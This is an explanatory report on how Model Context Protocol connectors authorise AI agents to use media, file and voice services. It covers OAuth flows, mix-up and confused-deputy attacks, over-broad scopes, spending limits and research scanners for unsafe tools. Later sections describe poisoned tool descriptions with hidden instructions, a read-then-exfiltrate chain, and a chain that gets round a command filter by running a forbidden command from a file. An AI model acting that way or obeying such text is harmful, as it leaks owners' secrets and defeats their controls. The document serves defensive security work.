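
It can also lead to odd purchases. If a ChatGPT user asks for a picture, ChatGPT could send the request to Higgsfield, which could pass it to an OpenAI model. The user would then spend Higgsfield credits on a picture from OpenAI, the company that already runs ChatGPT.

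The owner may not know which model made the picture or which company runs that model. ElevenLabs advertises that its agent "picks the right models" for a campaign, and MCP doesn't require a tool's reply to include the model's name.

If the owner uploads private material, such as a photograph of packaging that won't be in shops until March, the reseller may have to send it to the model company, with which the owner has no agreement. Disconnecting the reseller later prevents new orders but doesn't delete material that another company already holds. The owner would have to ask the reseller where it went.

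The host companies' rules instead address software that uses someone else's service without permission. Anthropic's policy requires developers to own or control the API endpoints (the addresses for sending commands) that their software connects to. Its checklist also accepts APIs that a developer may "legitimately proxy", or pass requests to. OpenAI rejects plugins that mainly serve as unofficial connectors to another company's service. A reseller with a proper contract could probably satisfy both companies' rules, because its MCP server calls its own API, which then calls the other company's model.

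Neither company requires a connector to name whose model generated the media. OpenAI does require a privacy policy listing the categories of recipients of personal data, but a reseller could perhaps meet that requirement with a phrase as general as "AI model providers".

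## How does a user's sign-in become permission for an agent?

To connect the file store to the assistant, the roastery's owner signs in, reads a page that describes the access and presses "Allow". These visible steps take less than a minute. They give the assistant an access token through a sequence defined in Model Context Protocol's July 2026 authorization specification.

OAuth divides the work among four parties. The owner grants access, and the client requests and uses it. The file store's MCP server holds the files and checks tokens. An authorization server signs the owner in and issues the tokens. This server may belong to the company behind the file store or to a separate identity provider, so Dissanayaka (2026) warns in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* against treating it and the MCP server as one thing.

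### Finding the right sign-in page

The client first sends its request to the file store without a token. The server refuses with HTTP status code 401, "Unauthorized", and explains where to go next:

```http
HTTP/1.1 401 Unauthorized
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer
  resource_metadata="https://files.example/.well-known/oauth-protected-resource",
  scope="files:write"
```

`resource_metadata` is the address of a short document that lists the authorization servers the file store trusts. `scope` is the permission this request needs. The client can use the refusal to find out where to send the owner, even if the assistant has never used this file store before.

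The client then fetches a second document, from the authorization server, that lists the addresses for signing in and collecting tokens. The document also includes the server's identifier, called the `issuer`, and the client must reject the document if this differs from the issuer it looked up. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Server Discovery* (2026) gives the example of a document at `attacker.example` that lists `honest.example` as its issuer. Without the check, an attacker could pass off its own addresses as those of another company.

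These checks don't show whether the owner chose the right file store, because an imitation server can name an imitation authorization server whose documents match its own. A hostile server can also list addresses inside a company's private network to try to get a client running there to fetch them. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* recommends that clients block such addresses.

### Identifying the assistant

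The authorization server also has to identify the application requesting access. Traditionally, a developer registers an application on the service's website and receives an identifier. Parecki (2025) notes that this works well with one central service, such as Google, but it works badly when any assistant may connect to any server.

MCP's preferred method for strangers is a Client ID Metadata Document. The host company publishes a small file on the web, and the file's address serves as the client's identifier:

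```json
{
  "client_id": "https://assistant.example/client.json",
  "client_name": "RoasteryAssistant",
  "redirect_uris": ["http://127.0.0.1:3000/callback"]
}
```

`client_id` must match the file's address exactly. `client_name` is the name the owner will see on the consent page. `redirect_uris` lists the addresses where the authorization server may send its answer, here an address on the owner's computer. Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) requires the authorization server to check every request against that list. If an attacker uses the assistant's `client_id` but asks for the answer to be sent to `attacker.example`, the server refuses.

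An older method, dynamic client registration, lets a client send its details to the authorization server and receive an identifier in return. Anyone can register a client under a familiar name this way. MCP has deprecated the method but still allows it for compatibility. Its replacement, described in *OAuth Client ID Metadata Document* (Parecki and Smith, 2026), is still an IETF draft.

A metadata document proves that the host company controls a web domain, but not which program is listening at an address on the owner's computer. A malicious program could present the real assistant's identifier, listen at a local address and wait for the owner to approve a page that shows the real assistant's name. Authorization servers must therefore display the hostname of the redirect address, and MCP recommends an extra warning when every listed address is local.

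### Consent and the code exchange

Before it opens the browser, the client creates a random secret, the verifier, and computes a scrambled version of it, the challenge:

challenge = SHA-256(verifier)

In Proof Key for Code Exchange (PKCE), the client keeps a verifier and sends the verifier's SHA-256 hash, called the challenge, with its request for access. SHA-256 is a hash function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse.

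The owner now signs in and sees the consent page, which should show the assistant's name and the access it requests. This page prevents an application from gaining access merely by requesting it, and it's the only step in the sequence where a person makes a decision. Dissanayaka points out that OAuth records this consent once, while the agent may rely on it for hundreds of later calls.

If the owner approves, the browser returns to the assistant with a one-time authorization code. A faulty redirect or another program could expose the code, so the client must send both the code and the verifier directly to the authorization server to get a token. The server hashes the verifier and compares the result with the earlier challenge. Someone who steals only the code can't get a token. If the authorization server doesn't advertise support for PKCE, the client must stop.

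Two further checks protect the answer that comes back through the browser. First, the client should send a random value called `state` and discard any answer that doesn't include the same value. Otherwise, an attacker could trick the owner's assistant into completing a sign-in that the attacker started. The agent might then save pictures of the roastery's unreleased packaging to the attacker's account.

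The other check is for assistants that use several authorization servers. Suppose the owner has also connected a free sound-effects service run by an attacker. When the client tries to sign in there, the attacker forwards the browser to the file store's genuine sign-in page. The owner approves, and the file store's authorization server issues a code. But the client recorded the attacker's server for this sign-in, so it would send the code there. PKCE doesn't prevent this, because the client would send the verifier too.

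This is a mix-up attack. Since July, if the authorization response includes the issuer's identifier, the client must compare it with the issuer it recorded at the start. In the example, the two differ, so the client discards the code. Authorization servers are encouraged but not required to include the identifier, and this check doesn't protect the client when they leave it out. A later revision of Model Context Protocol is expected to require the identifier.

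After a successful exchange, the client repeats its original request with the access token, and the file store saves the narration. The token shows that the owner approved this client, but it may not identify which agent made the call.

### Which scopes the client requests

The client requests the scopes listed in the 401 refusal. If the refusal lists none, the client requests every scope in `scopes_supported`, a field in the server's metadata document. If that field is missing too, the client leaves the scope out of its request.

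Suppose the image and video service supports five scopes: `images:create`, `videos:create`, `library:read`, `library:delete` and `avatars:create`. The agent orders the product picture, then the clip, and then looks for a picture from last month's campaign. The owner approves each request.

| Agent's action | Server's refusal | Scopes after approval |
|---|---|---|
| Order the picture | 401, names `images:create` | `images:create` |
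| Order the clip | 403, names `videos:create` | `images:create`, `videos:create` |
| Search the library | 403, names `library:read` | `images:create`, `videos:create`, `library:read` |

A 403 "Forbidden" status here means that the token is valid but lacks a scope the call needs. The client responds with step-up authorization, in which it requests that scope along with all those it requested before, then retries the call.

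The client has to combine the old and new scopes because the server only has to name what the current call requires. If the client had requested `videos:create` alone, its new token could not have created pictures. The server would have refused the next picture request, and the client could have kept switching between two tokens, sending the owner to the consent page each time. Descope's *What the July 2026 MCP Revision Means for Identity* explains that the July revision made the client responsible for keeping track of scopes.

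Under this rule, the set of scopes can grow but never shrink. It also includes scopes the client has requested, even if the owner did not grant them. If the owner had refused `library:read`, a client that followed the instructions literally would have asked for it again in its next request. Model Context Protocol does advise clients to remember recent refusals, which should reduce repeated requests.

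If the first refusal had named no scope, the client would have requested all five, including permission to delete the owner's library, before making any pictures. The maintainers reason that a general-purpose client knows too little about each service to choose scopes, so the authorization server and the user should decide. They tell services to list only a basic minimum of scopes, but even those can allow more than the task requires.

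### Why a token should work at only one server

The roastery's assistant holds tokens for four services, some of which may share an authorization server. Suppose an attacker breaks into the music service, copies the token the assistant uses there and tries it at the file store. If the file store checks only that the token is genuine and hasn't expired, the attacker gets in.

To prevent this, the client puts the intended server's address in a `resource` field when it requests access and again when it exchanges the code. The authorization server can then write that address into the token as its audience. A token whose audience is `https://music.example/mcp` should fail at `https://files.example/mcp`, because every MCP server must reject tokens issued for other servers. Dissanayaka considers audience confusion the most common exploit in production.

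How an MCP server verifies that a token was meant for it depends on the authorization server. The client must send the `resource` parameter even to an authorization server that doesn't support it, and such a server may issue a token without an audience. The MCP server then needs another way to verify the token.

An audience also doesn't stop a thief from using the stolen music token at the music service itself. *Demonstrating Proof of Possession* (DPoP), another OAuth standard, addresses that problem. As *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) explains, DPoP ties a token to a secret key held by the client, which must supply a new proof with each request. MCP's core rules don't require DPoP, but they rely on secure storage and recommend short-lived tokens.

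A server also must not forward the client's token to another service. If an image reseller did so, the model company's records could show the wrong source for the request, and the client might use the same token to bypass the reseller's spending limits. Forwarding seems to be rare. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) scanned 14,353 servers and, after correcting for false alarms, estimated that about 0.54% of them (roughly 78) did it.

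### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a trusted program that someone tricks into using its authority for the wrong party. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) traces the problem to programs that get their authority from one source and the choice of how to use it from another, without checking that the two belong together.

In MCP, this can happen to a server that stands between assistants and another company's service. Suppose the owner reaches the file store through an intermediary of this kind. The file store knows the intermediary by one fixed identifier, whichever assistant is using it. Model Context Protocol describes an attack that would run as follows:

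1. The owner connects an honest assistant and approves the intermediary at the file store, which leaves a cookie in the owner's browser to remember the approval.
2. An attacker registers a client of its own with the intermediary, gives a redirect address on the attacker's website and sends the owner a link.
3. The owner clicks the link. The file store's authorization server finds the cookie and skips the consent page.
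4. The authorization server sends a code to the intermediary, which exchanges it for a token and then sends a code of its own to the attacker's address.
5. The attacker exchanges this second code for a token and can reach the owner's files through the intermediary.

The file store applied its rules correctly, since the owner did approve the intermediary. PKCE does not stop the attack because the attacker started the request and holds the verifier.

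The intermediary therefore has to record which clients each user has approved. Before sending the browser to the file store, it must show a consent page that names the new client, the scopes and the redirect address. An owner who clicked the link would then see a request from an unfamiliar application.

Intermediaries are common. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 119 servers that use OAuth and found that 81 of them connected to another service in the user's name. The study doesn't count how many of the 81 were vulnerable to this attack.

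### Refreshing and revoking access

Short-lived access tokens limit the damage from theft but are inconvenient for long jobs. If tokens last an hour and the agent spends eight hours producing variations of the advertisement while the owner is asleep, it must renew its token seven times.

A refresh token is a second credential that the client can exchange for a new access token without involving the owner. If the authorization server offers a scope called `offline_access`, the client can use it to request a refresh token, but the server decides whether to issue one. In *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, Tabata (2026) considers refresh tokens particularly important for agents because an agent's work may continue long after the user's last action.

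A stolen refresh token is more dangerous than a stolen access token because the thief can keep using it to get new access tokens. Many desktop assistants can't reliably store a secret securely, so the authorization server must replace their refresh token each time they use it. If a thief and the real client both use the same token, the server can detect the theft on the second attempt and cancel the access.

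MCP's authorization rules don't describe how a user takes permission back, so the method depends on the service. Progress's *Protected resource metadata and RFC 9728 compliance* shows a server that lists one address for revoking tokens and another for checking whether a token is still active.

The second address matters because revocation may not take effect at once. According to FlowHunt's *MCP Authentication and Authorization*, a stolen access token keeps working for its full lifetime, even if the user logs out or revokes the session. This is true when the MCP server checks only the token's contents. If the video service issues a one-hour token at 10:00 and the owner revokes access at 10:10, the agent could continue to order clips until 11:00. A server that checks with the authorization server on every call could refuse the agent's next order.

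Removing a connector in the assistant may delete only the assistant's copies of the tokens. An owner who suspects theft should also revoke access in the service's own account settings.

### Servers outside the sequence

Authorization is optional in MCP, so a hosted server can offer its tools to anyone who finds its address. This is reasonable for a public weather forecast but risky for a service that charges an account.

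Under the specification, local servers should take credentials from their environment instead of following this sequence. The source is typically an environment variable, a named value that the host passes to the program when it starts. For a voice service, the credential is usually an API key. The owner sees no consent page. The key has no audience, and it has no scopes unless the service lets customers restrict it.

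A large share of servers still run locally. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) counted 24,135 servers in the public registry on 22 August 2026, of which 43.6% could only run locally and 49.7% were only available as hosted services. Five weeks earlier, local-only servers were the larger group. *Ads for Agents* (2026) searched far more widely in November and found 332,130 hosted-only servers, 151,497 local-only packages (30% of the total) and 21,129 servers with both versions. The two counts cover different populations, so the gap between them is weak evidence of how fast the local-only share is falling.

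### Company-managed sign-in

If each of an advertising agency's 40 employees connects five services to one assistant, the agency has 200 separate approvals. Descope, which sells identity software, calls this "consent sprawl", in which administrators have no central view of the approvals and must revoke them one at a time.

Enterprise-Managed Authorization, an optional extension to MCP, moves the access decision to the identity provider (such as Okta or Microsoft Entra) that the company already uses for its other software. An employee signs in to the assistant with a company account. When the agent needs the video service, the client requests access from the identity provider, which applies the administrator's policy and issues a signed statement. The video service's authorization server checks the statement and issues its own token.

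The employee doesn't see a consent page for the video service. Auth0's *Model Context Protocol Nov 2025 Specification Update* (2026) describes this as a shift in authorization from the individual to the organization. When an employee leaves, the administrator can cut off access to all five services in one place, although tokens already issued may work until they expire. But if the administrator sets an overly permissive policy, it applies to everyone at once, and no employee can refuse it.

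Companies also run agents that act for no particular person. *A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* (2026) gives the example of an Office 365 server used by both employees and a nightly program that compiles a team calendar. An employee's assistant should access only that employee's mailbox. The nightly program signs in with its own account and must not be able to act as any employee. If a configuration mistake lets the program obtain an employee's token, the server becomes a confused deputy.

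The software company Atlassian already uses the extension in production, according to Descope. Most companies will probably have to run it alongside older methods for some time. Archestra's *State of MCP, mid-2026 snapshot* reports that company gateways, which sit between employees' assistants and many servers, have to accept four kinds of credential, including old fixed tokens, because clients and servers don't upgrade together. The roastery's owner would gain little from any of this because they work alone.

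### How many servers use OAuth?

The best figures come from Zhou and colleagues, who used internet search tools to find 7,973 working hosted servers.

| Method | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No authentication | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| Fixed token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

OAuth was slightly more common than fixed credentials, but servers that required no authentication outnumbered both. Most of the open servers the researchers sampled seemed to be tests or demonstrations, but one exposed more than 5,000 customer records from an internal business system. The search tools may have missed servers behind firewalls and content-delivery networks, where companies often put their more carefully managed services.

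An earlier survey, *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025), found much less use of OAuth. It used a language model to read the instructions for about 5,200 open-source servers. Around 53% relied on fixed keys or tokens and 8.5% on OAuth, while 79% of the servers' API keys came from environment variables. The two studies don't show that OAuth use rose from 8.5% to 30%, because Skverer's sample included local servers, for which MCP doesn't recommend OAuth, and the model couldn't identify the credential type for about a quarter of the servers.

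*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) reports that 380 of 414 hosted servers (91.8%) lacked OAuth in July 2026. Padilla excluded servers that answered the first contact with an authentication error, which is how a properly protected server should respond, so the figure covers only servers open enough to test and can't serve as an adoption rate.

Whether a server requires credentials may depend more on where it is hosted than on who developed it. Sohail (2026), in *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, reached 56 servers on Smithery, a hosting platform that puts its customers' servers behind an OAuth sign-in. Of these, 53 required credentials and none was open. Among 20 servers hosted elsewhere, 10 required credentials and 7 were open. The platform's default setting is a plausible explanation, though the sample is small and careful developers may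 prefer Smithery.

None of these studies reports separate figures for media services. ElevenLabs' move from a pasted key to an OAuth sign-in is in line with MCP's recommendations, but one company's change doesn't show what other media services do.

Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that use OAuth, and all of them had at least one flaw in how they implemented it. On 114, anyone could register a client with any redirect address. On 72, the consent page didn't show where the authorization response would be sent. And 81 accepted requests with a missing or weakened proof key. The researchers could test only servers that allowed dynamic registration, so these rates may not hold for OAuth servers in general. The tests also predate the July revision.

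These flaws are worse in combination. On one server, an attacker could have sent the owner a sign-in link that directed the code to the attacker's website and left out the proof key. Once the owner approved, the attacker could have exchanged the code for a token. The authorization server has to refuse the request, because the attacker's link never passes through the assistant and even a well-built assistant can't block it.

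## Why are the permissions often wider than the task?

Even a sign-in with none of these flaws can give an agent far more authority than its task requires, because services usually define permissions around parts of their product, such as voice agents or speech generation. An owner who wants 25 seconds of narration has to choose from those permissions.

### What an ElevenLabs sign-in permits

Suppose the roastery uses ElevenLabs for narration and for a voice agent that answers customers' calls about deliveries. The owner connects ElevenLabs to the assistant to make the advertisement. ElevenLabs' guide to its hosted server describes permissions for reading voice agents, changing them and generating speech. ElevenLabs' release notes list the agent permissions as `convai_read` and `convai_write`.

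| Permission | What the assistant can do with it | Needed for the narration? |
|---|---|---|
| `convai_read` | Read agents' settings and their conversations with customers | No |
| `convai_write` | Create, change and delete agents | No |
| Text to Speech | Generate speech | Yes |

An assistant with all three could read a customer's complaint about a late delivery, or delete the agent that took the call. Narration needs much less access. A third-party speech server listed on pkg.go.dev, a directory of software packages, works with an ElevenLabs API key that can only read the account's voices and generate speech. The restricted connector in Claude's directory still includes the agent tools, so it doesn't limit an assistant to narration.

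The guide lists no permission for generating images, video or music. It covers only the agent tools, so separate permissions may well exist, but the owner would have to look for them on the consent screen. The guide also doesn't cover whether the owner can decline one permission and keep the others. Its instructions are to choose a workspace, review the requested permissions and select "Authorize". OAuth allows a service to grant fewer scopes than the client requested, but only if the service offers that choice. If ElevenLabs offers only a yes or no, the owner must grant authority over the phone agent to get a narration.

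The guide also warns that changes to an agent go live immediately, without the draft stage that ElevenLabs' own editing assistant uses. This now seems out of date. On 9 November 2026, ElevenLabs began letting assistants edit an agent's instructions in a draft. Since 17 November, edits stay in a draft until the assistant calls a separate publishing tool, according to Releasebot's *Eleven Labs Release Notes* (2026), a collection of the company's update notices. The owner can now require approval only for publishing. If the publishing tool runs automatically, the draft stage adds little protection. ElevenLabs still advertises that users can change an agent and "push it live in the same turn".

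Permissions can also widen after the owner has approved them. The 9 November update added 24 tools for inspecting agents, all under existing permissions, so an assistant connected in October could use them without a new consent screen. The 17 November update added 39 more, including tools for workspace secrets and batch calling (phoning many people at once). Connected assistants then had to ask for consent again, but Releasebot attributes that to two new read permissions. If the batch-calling tools can start calls, that ability seems to have come under the permission to make changes, which owners had already granted.

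When ElevenLabs announced the connector, it said it chose the tools so that Claude could combine them to finish whole jobs, such as copying a voice agent for a new market and changing its voice and greeting. Someone who runs voice agents would want all of this. The permissions are too wide for the roastery because it only needs narration, which is a small part of what the connector does.

### What the owner needs to limit

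Scopes usually separate permission to read, change and generate, but people who order media need limits within a single action. The owner might want the limits below for the narration, which costs $0.40 per reading.

| Limit | For the advertisement | With permission to generate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Voice | `warm-alto` only | Any voice the account can use |
| Number | Up to 5 readings | Any number |
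| Money | $2.00 | Whatever the account can spend |
| Use | This advertisement | Any use |

The voice service could enforce the first three limits, since it receives the name of the voice with each call and keeps a record of charges. A voice limit would matter if the account also held a copy of the owner's voice, which the agent could otherwise use for a message the owner never approved. The service can't enforce the limit on use, because once the agent has downloaded the narration, the service can't tell whether it ends up in the advertisement or on the roastery's answering machine.

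Limits on number and money matter most for video. If the owner leaves the agent to make variations for eight hours, and it orders one four-minute clip after another, it can finish 120 clips at a cost of $480. The most it can spend is:

spending = price × clips at once × (time available ÷ time per clip)

Generating four clips at once raises the bill to $1,920. ElevenLabs lets enterprise customers cap how many speech, music and dubbing requests a software account's key can run at the same time. This cap slows the spending but doesn't limit the total.

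The music service, Suno, has a similar gap. Its setup page describes no separate budget for the connector, though a connected assistant can report how many credits the user has left. The assistant can also remix songs from the user's library and generate vocals in the user's saved voices, but the roastery needs neither for an instrumental track.

### Controls in the assistant

The host provides a second layer of control. In Claude, the roastery's owner can switch off every ElevenLabs tool except speech generation and require approval before each reading. If an administrator has set these controls, employees can tighten them for themselves but can't loosen them.

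| Control | Who enforces it | Who can loosen it |
|---|---|---|
| Permission granted at sign-in | ElevenLabs | The user, by granting more |
| Tool disabled by an administrator | The host | An administrator |
| Tool disabled by a user | The host | That user |
| Instruction to the model, such as "only make narration" | Nobody | Not applicable |

An instruction is the weakest of these because the model may ignore or misunderstand it. In *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, Soldani (2026) considers mistaking instructions for enforced controls to be part of the most common cause of losing control of an agent. This is a practitioner's judgement and is not based on a count of incidents.

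The host's settings don't change what the access token allows. If the owner disables the deletion tool in Claude and a thief then steals the token, ElevenLabs would still accept the thief's request to delete the phone agent. The settings also don't carry over to other assistants, so an owner who also connects ElevenLabs to ChatGPT has to restrict the tools there.

A permission setting also applies to a whole tool. The owner can allow speech generation but can't limit it to the `warm-alto` voice. The owner can check the voice only in the approval prompt, and only if the host shows the tool's inputs there.

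### Read-only and destructive tools

Servers can attach labels to their tools that help a host decide when to ask for approval. A read-only label marks a tool that changes nothing, and a destructive label marks one that may delete or overwrite something rather than only add to it. Zep, a company that stores memories for AI agents, announces both labels for its tools in an update notice titled *Project Admins can invite project members*. The labels suit a memory store well because most of its tools look up, add or delete something.

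They suit media generation poorly:

| Tool | Read-only? | Destructive? | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| List the voices | Yes | No | None |
| Generate the narration | No, it adds a file | No | $0.40 |
| Generate the clip | No, it adds a file | No | $4.00 |
| Delete the phone agent | No | Yes | None |

A host that asks for approval only before destructive calls would let the agent order all 120 clips without asking the owner. The video service could label its tool destructive to trigger an approval request, but the owner would then see a deletion warning for every clip and might read it less carefully when the agent was about to delete something.

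The labels can't mark a tool that spends money. ElevenLabs' older local server put a cost warning in the tool's description instead. A model can read that warning, but the host's software can't reliably turn free text into a rule such as "ask me about anything over $1". A standard price field would make the rule possible. A dishonest server could still enter a false price, so the host would need to trust the server or check the charge afterwards.

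### How carefully do people approve requests?

*MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) classifies consent fatigue as a threat to MCP systems. It occurs when people see so many requests that they approve them out of habit. The classification doesn't include how often this happens, so it is little help in estimating how much protection a prompt adds.

A high approval rate would not prove that users are careless. If 95 of 100 requests are harmless, a careful user would still approve 95, close to the 100 a careless user would approve. A better experiment would add requests that the user should refuse, such as a narration in the wrong voice, and count how many the user approves.

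If the owner rejects two clips for the advertisement, the agent makes six paid orders and saves four files, which means ten approvals if the assistant asks every time. Asking only about the clips would reduce this to three prompts and still cover $12.00 of the $13.00 total. But the $0.40 narration could do the most harm if the agent chose the wrong voice, so the owner should probably keep approving it, even though a rule based on price would let it through.

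Some hosts show fewer permission prompts by letting software approve actions. Soldani describes an automatic mode in Claude Code in which a classifier, a program that sorts actions into categories, approves them in place of a person. A classifier doesn't get tired, but it would have to infer from what the owner had told the assistant whether they wanted a third clip.

### Can software detect excessive permissions?

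Shen and colleagues classify the broader problem, tools requesting more access than they need, as a separate threat, MCP-05, "Excessive Permissions / Overexposure". They included a threat only if they found documented evidence that someone had carried it out, in a laboratory or in practice, so the entry is evidence that the problem occurs, but not of how often. They group it with threats that need enforced policies and controls while the agent is running.

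Huang, Huang and Milani Fard (2026), in *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities*, present a program called mcp-sec-audit that looks for risky abilities before anyone installs a server. It works in two ways:

- The static analysis searches Python code and tool descriptions for patterns associated with actions such as writing files or running commands.
- The dynamic analysis runs the server in a sandbox, sends it hostile inputs and records which files it opens, which commands it runs and which network connections it makes.

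The program then adds up the abilities it found, weighted by risk, to give a score out of 100. The researchers tested it on poisoned tools, whose descriptions contain hidden instructions for the model, and on nine servers that other developers deliberately made vulnerable.

| Test | Flagged |
|---|---|
| Poisoned tools, static analysis | 367 of 491 (74.7%) |
| Vulnerable Python servers, static analysis | 2 of 2 |
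| Vulnerable JavaScript servers, static analysis | 0 of 7 |
| All vulnerable servers, dynamic analysis | 9 of 9 |

The static analysis missed every JavaScript server because it doesn't yet support that language. It also rated 92.3% of the poisoned tools low risk and the rest medium, with a maximum score of 49.05. The paper suggests that a company could automatically block servers rated critical, but that rule would have let through every poisoned tool in the test.

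The perfect result in the sandbox is also hard to interpret. Five of the JavaScript servers each scored 60.7, although they had different flaws. One had outdated software packages, and another imitated a different server's name. The sandbox may have detected ordinary activity common to all five, such as opening files, rather than the flaws.

Huang and colleagues tested no harmless servers, so a program that flagged every server would also have scored 9 of 9. They acknowledge that harmless code can match their patterns, but they don't report how often it does.

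That missing false-alarm rate largely determines whether the program is useful. Suppose 40 of 1,000 servers are malicious and the program catches 30 of them, or 75%. If it also flags 10% of the 960 harmless servers, that adds 96 false alarms, and only 24% of the flagged servers are malicious (30 of 126). If it flags half of the harmless servers, the share falls to 6% (30 of 510), and a reviewer would have to examine an average of 17 flagged servers to find each malicious one.

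These results also can't measure excess on their own, because someone has to compare each ability with the task. For example, a local voice server has to contact the voice company and may save a file, so the program could correctly report network access and file writing even though the narration needs both. None of the nine categories reported for the poisoned tools covers spending money or choosing a voice.

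Most customers couldn't run the full test on a hosted service, because they can see its tool descriptions but don't have the code to search or the program to run in a sandbox.

### What would narrower access cost?

The simplest improvement is to start with fewer permissions. Cloudflare (2026), a network and hosting company, lets users choose "Minimal" on the consent page for its MCP server and approve other permissions when later calls require them. If ElevenLabs offered a similar option, the roastery's assistant could start with permission only to generate speech.

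Step-up authorization, in which an assistant requests more permissions only when it needs them, interrupts the user more often and works only in assistants that support it. Permissions also accumulate, so a connection used for many different jobs can still end up with broad access. Even a very narrow permission to generate speech doesn't limit how many times the agent can use it.

ElevenLabs already has finer permissions for API keys, with separate ones for downloading past recordings and managing voice collections. A key restricted to speech may therefore grant less access than the sign-in meant to replace it. But the owner would have to protect the key from theft and find a local server that accepts it.

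#### Structured permission requests

RFC 9396, an IETF standard from 2023, lets an application send a structured description of the access it wants. A request for the narration might look like this:

```json
[
  {
    "type": "media_generation",
    "actions": ["generate_speech"],
    "voice": "warm-alto",
    "max_generations": 5,
    "max_cost_usd": "2.00",
    "purpose": "Roastery advertisement"
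  }
]
```

`type` identifies the kind of request, which determines how the authorization server interprets the other fields. `actions` lists what the agent may do. The standard defines these two fields, and the other four are invented for this example. `voice` names the permitted voice, `max_generations` limits the number of readings, `max_cost_usd` sets the budget in dollars, and `purpose` records the intended use. The consent page could then ask the owner to approve up to five readings in one voice for no more than $2.00.

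This comes closest to what the owner needs, but it requires the most work. The voice service has to count the readings and refuse the sixth, because the standard only describes the limits. Assistants and services would also have to agree on the fields. If every voice company invented its own, developers would have to adapt each assistant to each service, which is the work MCP was meant to avoid. The owner has to choose the numbers in advance, and the agent will have to ask again if five readings aren't enough. The `purpose` field would record what the owner intended, but the service couldn't use it to enforce that intention.

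#### Spending caps and expiry dates

A spending cap is much easier to introduce. An ElevenLabs administrator can set a monthly credit limit for a member or for a service account, which belongs to a program instead of a person. Suppose the image and video service offered the same control and the owner chose a limit worth $15. The overnight run would stop after three clips, having spent $12 instead of $480.

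A monthly cap can block useful orders as well as wasteful ones, though. The advertisement with two rejected clips costs $13, of which $12.10 goes to the image and video service. Work on a second advertisement in the same month would stop before the first clip, and the owner would have to raise the limit or wait for the next month. If the cap covers everything the person does at the service, work they do by hand also counts toward it.

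Short-lived access limits how long a mistake or theft can continue. ElevenLabs lets customers set a service account's API key to expire between 15 minutes and 90 days ahead. The advertisement's four pieces and two extra clips take 13 minutes to generate one after another. If all the services offered 15-minute keys, the owner would have two minutes left to look at the results, so a one-day key would be more practical.

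Somebody has to renew short-lived access, which is awkward when an AI agent is working overnight. A short lifetime also doesn't prevent a single large mistake, since the AI agent could delete the phone agent in the first second of access.

#### A separate workspace

A separate ElevenLabs workspace would probably help the roastery most, because it needs no change to MCP. A connection reaches only the workspace the user chooses at sign-in. The owner could create a second workspace that contains the narration voice but no phone agent or customer conversations. The assistant would then have no voice agents to delete, even though it would still have permission to delete them.

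Sharing a connection can widen an assistant's access. Workato, which sells software for linking business systems, offers a template for its own ElevenLabs server. Whoever builds the server can have each user sign in separately or let everyone use the builder's connection. If an agency's most senior employee builds it and shares their connection, a junior colleague's assistant can use that employee's access through any tool the server offers.

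A separate workspace may need its own subscription, and the owner has to set up the voice again and keep track of files in two places. One roastery can manage this, but an advertising agency that wanted to keep thirty clients apart would need thirty workspaces, and its employees would have to choose the right one each time they connected an assistant.

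## What new risks appear when several tools are connected at once?

A separate workspace limits what one connection can reach, but the advertisement uses four services together, and the agent can pass anything it receives from one service to another. It can therefore cause harm without exceeding any permission the owner granted.

### How a secret can end up in a public narration

Suppose the owner asks the assistant to write the script from the campaign notes in the file store. The notes contain the slogan, but they also mention that a hotel chain will start serving the roastery's coffee in March, which the owner has promised to keep secret until then. The model picks out the hotel deal as good advertising copy and puts it in the script.

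| Step | Service | What the service can observe |
|---|---|---|
| Open the campaign notes | File store | A permitted request for one document |
| Order the narration | Voice | 25 seconds of advertising copy |
| Save the audio in the website's folder | File store | A permitted upload of a sound file |

An agent can expose a secret by reading notes from a file store, sending them to a voice service and saving the narration back to the store, even though none of these requests looks wrong. The voice service has no way to detect that one sentence is secret. The file store handles both the notes and the narration, but the secret leaves as text and returns as audio, so a filter that compares words would have to transcribe the audio first.

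An agent can leak data by reading a file with one tool and then sending data out with another, a sequence Shen and colleagues call a "read-exfil chain". Each step appears legitimate, and the leak can be detected only by following the data from one tool to the next. Only the host handles the whole chain.

If a secret ends up in a narration script, the owner could catch the mistake by reading the script before approving the narration. If speech generation runs automatically, the voice company has the secret as soon as the agent sends the script, even if the owner deletes the audio a minute later.

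### How common are unsafe combinations?

*Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, November 2026) describes SCAN-MCP, a program that searches servers for unsafe chains of tools. Ordinary security scanners follow the calls a programmer wrote into the code, so they can't find these chains, in which neither tool's code calls the other and the model or user chooses the order later.

One of the study's examples is a server with two tools. The first writes files, and the second runs commands but refuses dangerous ones, such as those that delete files. Because the second tool checks only the command it receives, an agent can write the forbidden command into a file with the first tool and run that file with the second.

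SCAN-MCP works in three stages:

1. It finds the code behind each tool. A language model proposes the match, and the program checks it against the source.
2. It lists where each tool gets data and what the tool can affect, then asks a language model whether one tool's output or side effects could feed another. Fixed rules keep chains of up to four tools that start with untrusted input and end in a risky action.
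3. A language model drafts a test for each suspected flaw and names an effect that a person could observe.

The researchers ran it on 10,121 servers with 90,200 tools and got 27,123 reports, of which 8,422 (31%) involved chains. The reports are unconfirmed predictions. To find out how many were right, they sampled 100 servers and tested every report on those servers by hand on an isolated machine.

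| Type of report | Checked | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Single tool | 130 | 105 (81%) |
| Chain | 20 | 19 (95%) |
| Total | 150 | 124 (83%) |

In a follow-up test, running only the last tool in each of the 19 confirmed chains never caused the harm. This is good evidence that the danger came from the combination of tools, and a reviewer who tested the final tools one at a time would have missed all 19 chains.

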